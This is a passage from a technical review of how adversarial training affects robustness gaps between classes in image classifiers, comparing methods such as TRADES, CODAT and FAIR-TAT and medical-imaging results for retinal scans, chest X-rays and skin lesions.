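where $\bar R$ and $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ are the mean and variance of the losses over the classes, and $\eta$ now sets how far the weights may depart from equality. With three classes, losses of 1, 2 and 3, and $\eta=0.5$, the weights are 4%, 33% and 62%. Training with these weights amounts to minimizing the average loss plus a penalty for its spread, $\bar R+\sqrt{\eta\operatorname{Var}(R)}$.

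Zhi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. The table adds the average for the other nine classes, which follows from their figures. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy, and it treats all classes alike. WAT concentrates training on the worst class:

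| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, worst class | Accuracy under attack, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.8% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
| Weights and budgets (Xu and colleagues) | 83.5% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| Boundary images (Sun and colleagues) | 86.5% | 21.9% | 47.5% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 30.9% | 48.6% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% |

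CODAT raised the worst class by 13.5 points, while the other nine lost about 2 points on average. That is a good trade with ten classes, because the loss is spread over nine of them. In a classifier with two diagnoses, any loss would fall on the one other class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CODAT raised the worst class only from 1% to 2%. TRADES, which does not specifically target weak classes, beat the method of Sun and colleagues on both measures of robustness.

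Many later methods still assign different weights or budgets to classes, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). But extra weight may make attacks easier. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work in which corrections in favour of underrepresented groups did so by reducing the average distance from training images to the boundary. Medical researchers often give rare diseases extra weight for good clinical reasons, so this effect is worth checking for in each case.

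### Changing the labels or the training attack

A different approach leaves the classes alone and changes what the network has to learn. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, added a second part to each label, which records the transformation applied to the image. The network must then report the class and the transformation separately. They tested this on a ResNet50 with 1,000 classes of photographs and a budget of 0.03, and measured inequality by the standard deviation of the error rates over the classes:

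| Training | Clean error (spread) | Error under PGD (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.9% (15.7) | 94.1% (4.7) |
| Adversarial | 32.2% (17.8) | 70.3% (15.8) |
| Adversarial with added labels | 26.7% (16.8) | 32.7% (15.3) |

The added labels more than halved the average error under attack but reduced the spread between classes by only 3%, less than the paper's title suggests. The low average error also needs confirmation, because Amerehi and Healy used only PGD, and the extra labels may have made the network's gradients less useful to that attack.

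None of these methods deals with particular pairs. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, come closer by training on targeted attacks, each of which pushes an image from its source class towards one target class. They choose targets by their Class False Positive Score, so if the network often mislabels images as cats, it trains on many attacks towards "cat" and learns to resist them. They report that this improved the worst class more than choosing targets at random.

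But the score adds up errors from all source classes. It can show that "cat" is a dominant class, but not whether the errors come from dogs or frogs, or whether cats are mistaken for dogs as often as dogs are for cats. To reduce a direction gap, training would need a separate frequency for each ordered pair. *TRIX* instead uses untargeted attacks for weak classes and targeted attacks with random targets for strong ones, on the reasoning that strong classes need less pressure. Medi and colleagues report better accuracy for the worst class on three photograph collections, with no loss of overall accuracy.

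### Retraining medical classifiers on universal perturbations

Few medical studies report results by class after such training. The most detailed are those of Hirano and colleagues, who retrained their Inception V3 networks on universal perturbations in 2021. They built ten patterns against a network, added a randomly chosen one to half of the training images, trained for five more passes, and built a new pattern against the result. They repeated this cycle five times. Accuracy on clean test images did not change, but the effect on attacks differed greatly between collections:

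| Images | Predictions changed by an untargeted pattern, before | After five cycles | Where errors remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% | About 40% of normal scans, mostly read as DME |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% | Most images read as normal |
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% | Most images read as melanoma |

Retraining protected the diseased retinal scans almost completely but left healthy ones about ten times as vulnerable as the diseased ones, a difference the overall result doesn't show. Because the four classes have equal numbers of test scans, the normal scans account for about 10 of the 13.1 points, so only about 4% of the diseased scans can have changed. This is consistent with the earlier finding that healthy retinal scans are easier to change.

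For chest X-rays, retraining may have created a gap that hardly existed before. The original pattern changed 81.7% of predictions across two classes of equal size, so it must have changed at least 63% of each class, and the gap was at most 37 points. Retraining lowered the average vulnerability by 35 points, but the network then called most attacked images normal, and the remaining errors were mostly missed pneumonia. If all the changed predictions were for pneumonia X-rays, the new pattern flipped about 93% of those X-rays and no normal ones.

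In the skin network, the dominant class was actinic keratosis after the third cycle, benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. The training images stayed the same, so neither class size nor within-class variation can explain these shifts. They look more like the result of chance differences in where the decision boundary lay after each cycle.

Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. For patterns aimed at CNV or pneumonia, success fell from about 95% to the level expected without an attack. For patterns aimed at melanoma, the share of test images labelled melanoma fell from about 95% to 30%, compared with roughly 10% without an attack. The retrained classifier still labelled 30% of nevi and about 20% of benign keratoses and vascular lesions as melanoma. Hirano and colleagues did not repeat the test with nevus, normal retina or normal chest as the target, so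 their results don't show how the gap between directions changed.

This procedure is also milder than full adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for each image. A network can learn to ignore ten fixed patterns and still be vulnerable to a new one.

### Full adversarial training on medical images

Mouton and colleagues used the full procedure in 2026, with TRADES, ten steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at the same budget. The figures are balanced accuracies:

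| Images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT (organs) | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. The standard networks had reached, for example, 88.6% on tissue slides and 82.9% on retinal scans. But on most collections, the robust networks were much more accurate on images with blur, noise and similar damage. On damaged retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%.

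Mouton and colleagues give no results by class, but the pneumonia figures set an upper limit on the direction gap. The attack lowered the average of the two recalls by 9.8 points, which is a combined drop of 19.7 points. Even if the whole drop were in one class, the attack would have flipped at most 29% of that class's correctly classified images, so the gap is at most 29 points. A comparison with the standard network isn't possible at this budget, because the attack left almost none of that network's predictions correct.

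Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, removed unequal class size as a cause. They used 800 training images each of melanoma, nevus and benign keratosis. Their method reduces the perturbation for images whose loss rises more than average under attack and increases it for the rest, so it acts on single images instead of classes. Averaged over six networks, it gave these accuracies:

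| Training | Clean | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Adapted perturbations | 70.7% | 64.7% |

Li and colleagues also tabulated true and predicted classes for the three lesions in two of the networks. They conclude that their method made precision more even, both with and without an attack. The tables show rates only as shades of colour, so they suggest that the differences between classes shrank, but they are not precise enough to compare how often melanoma is classified as nevus with how often nevus is classified as melanoma. *GF-Score* (2026) measures robustness by class for any trained network without running attacks, but a score for each class would not give those two rates either.
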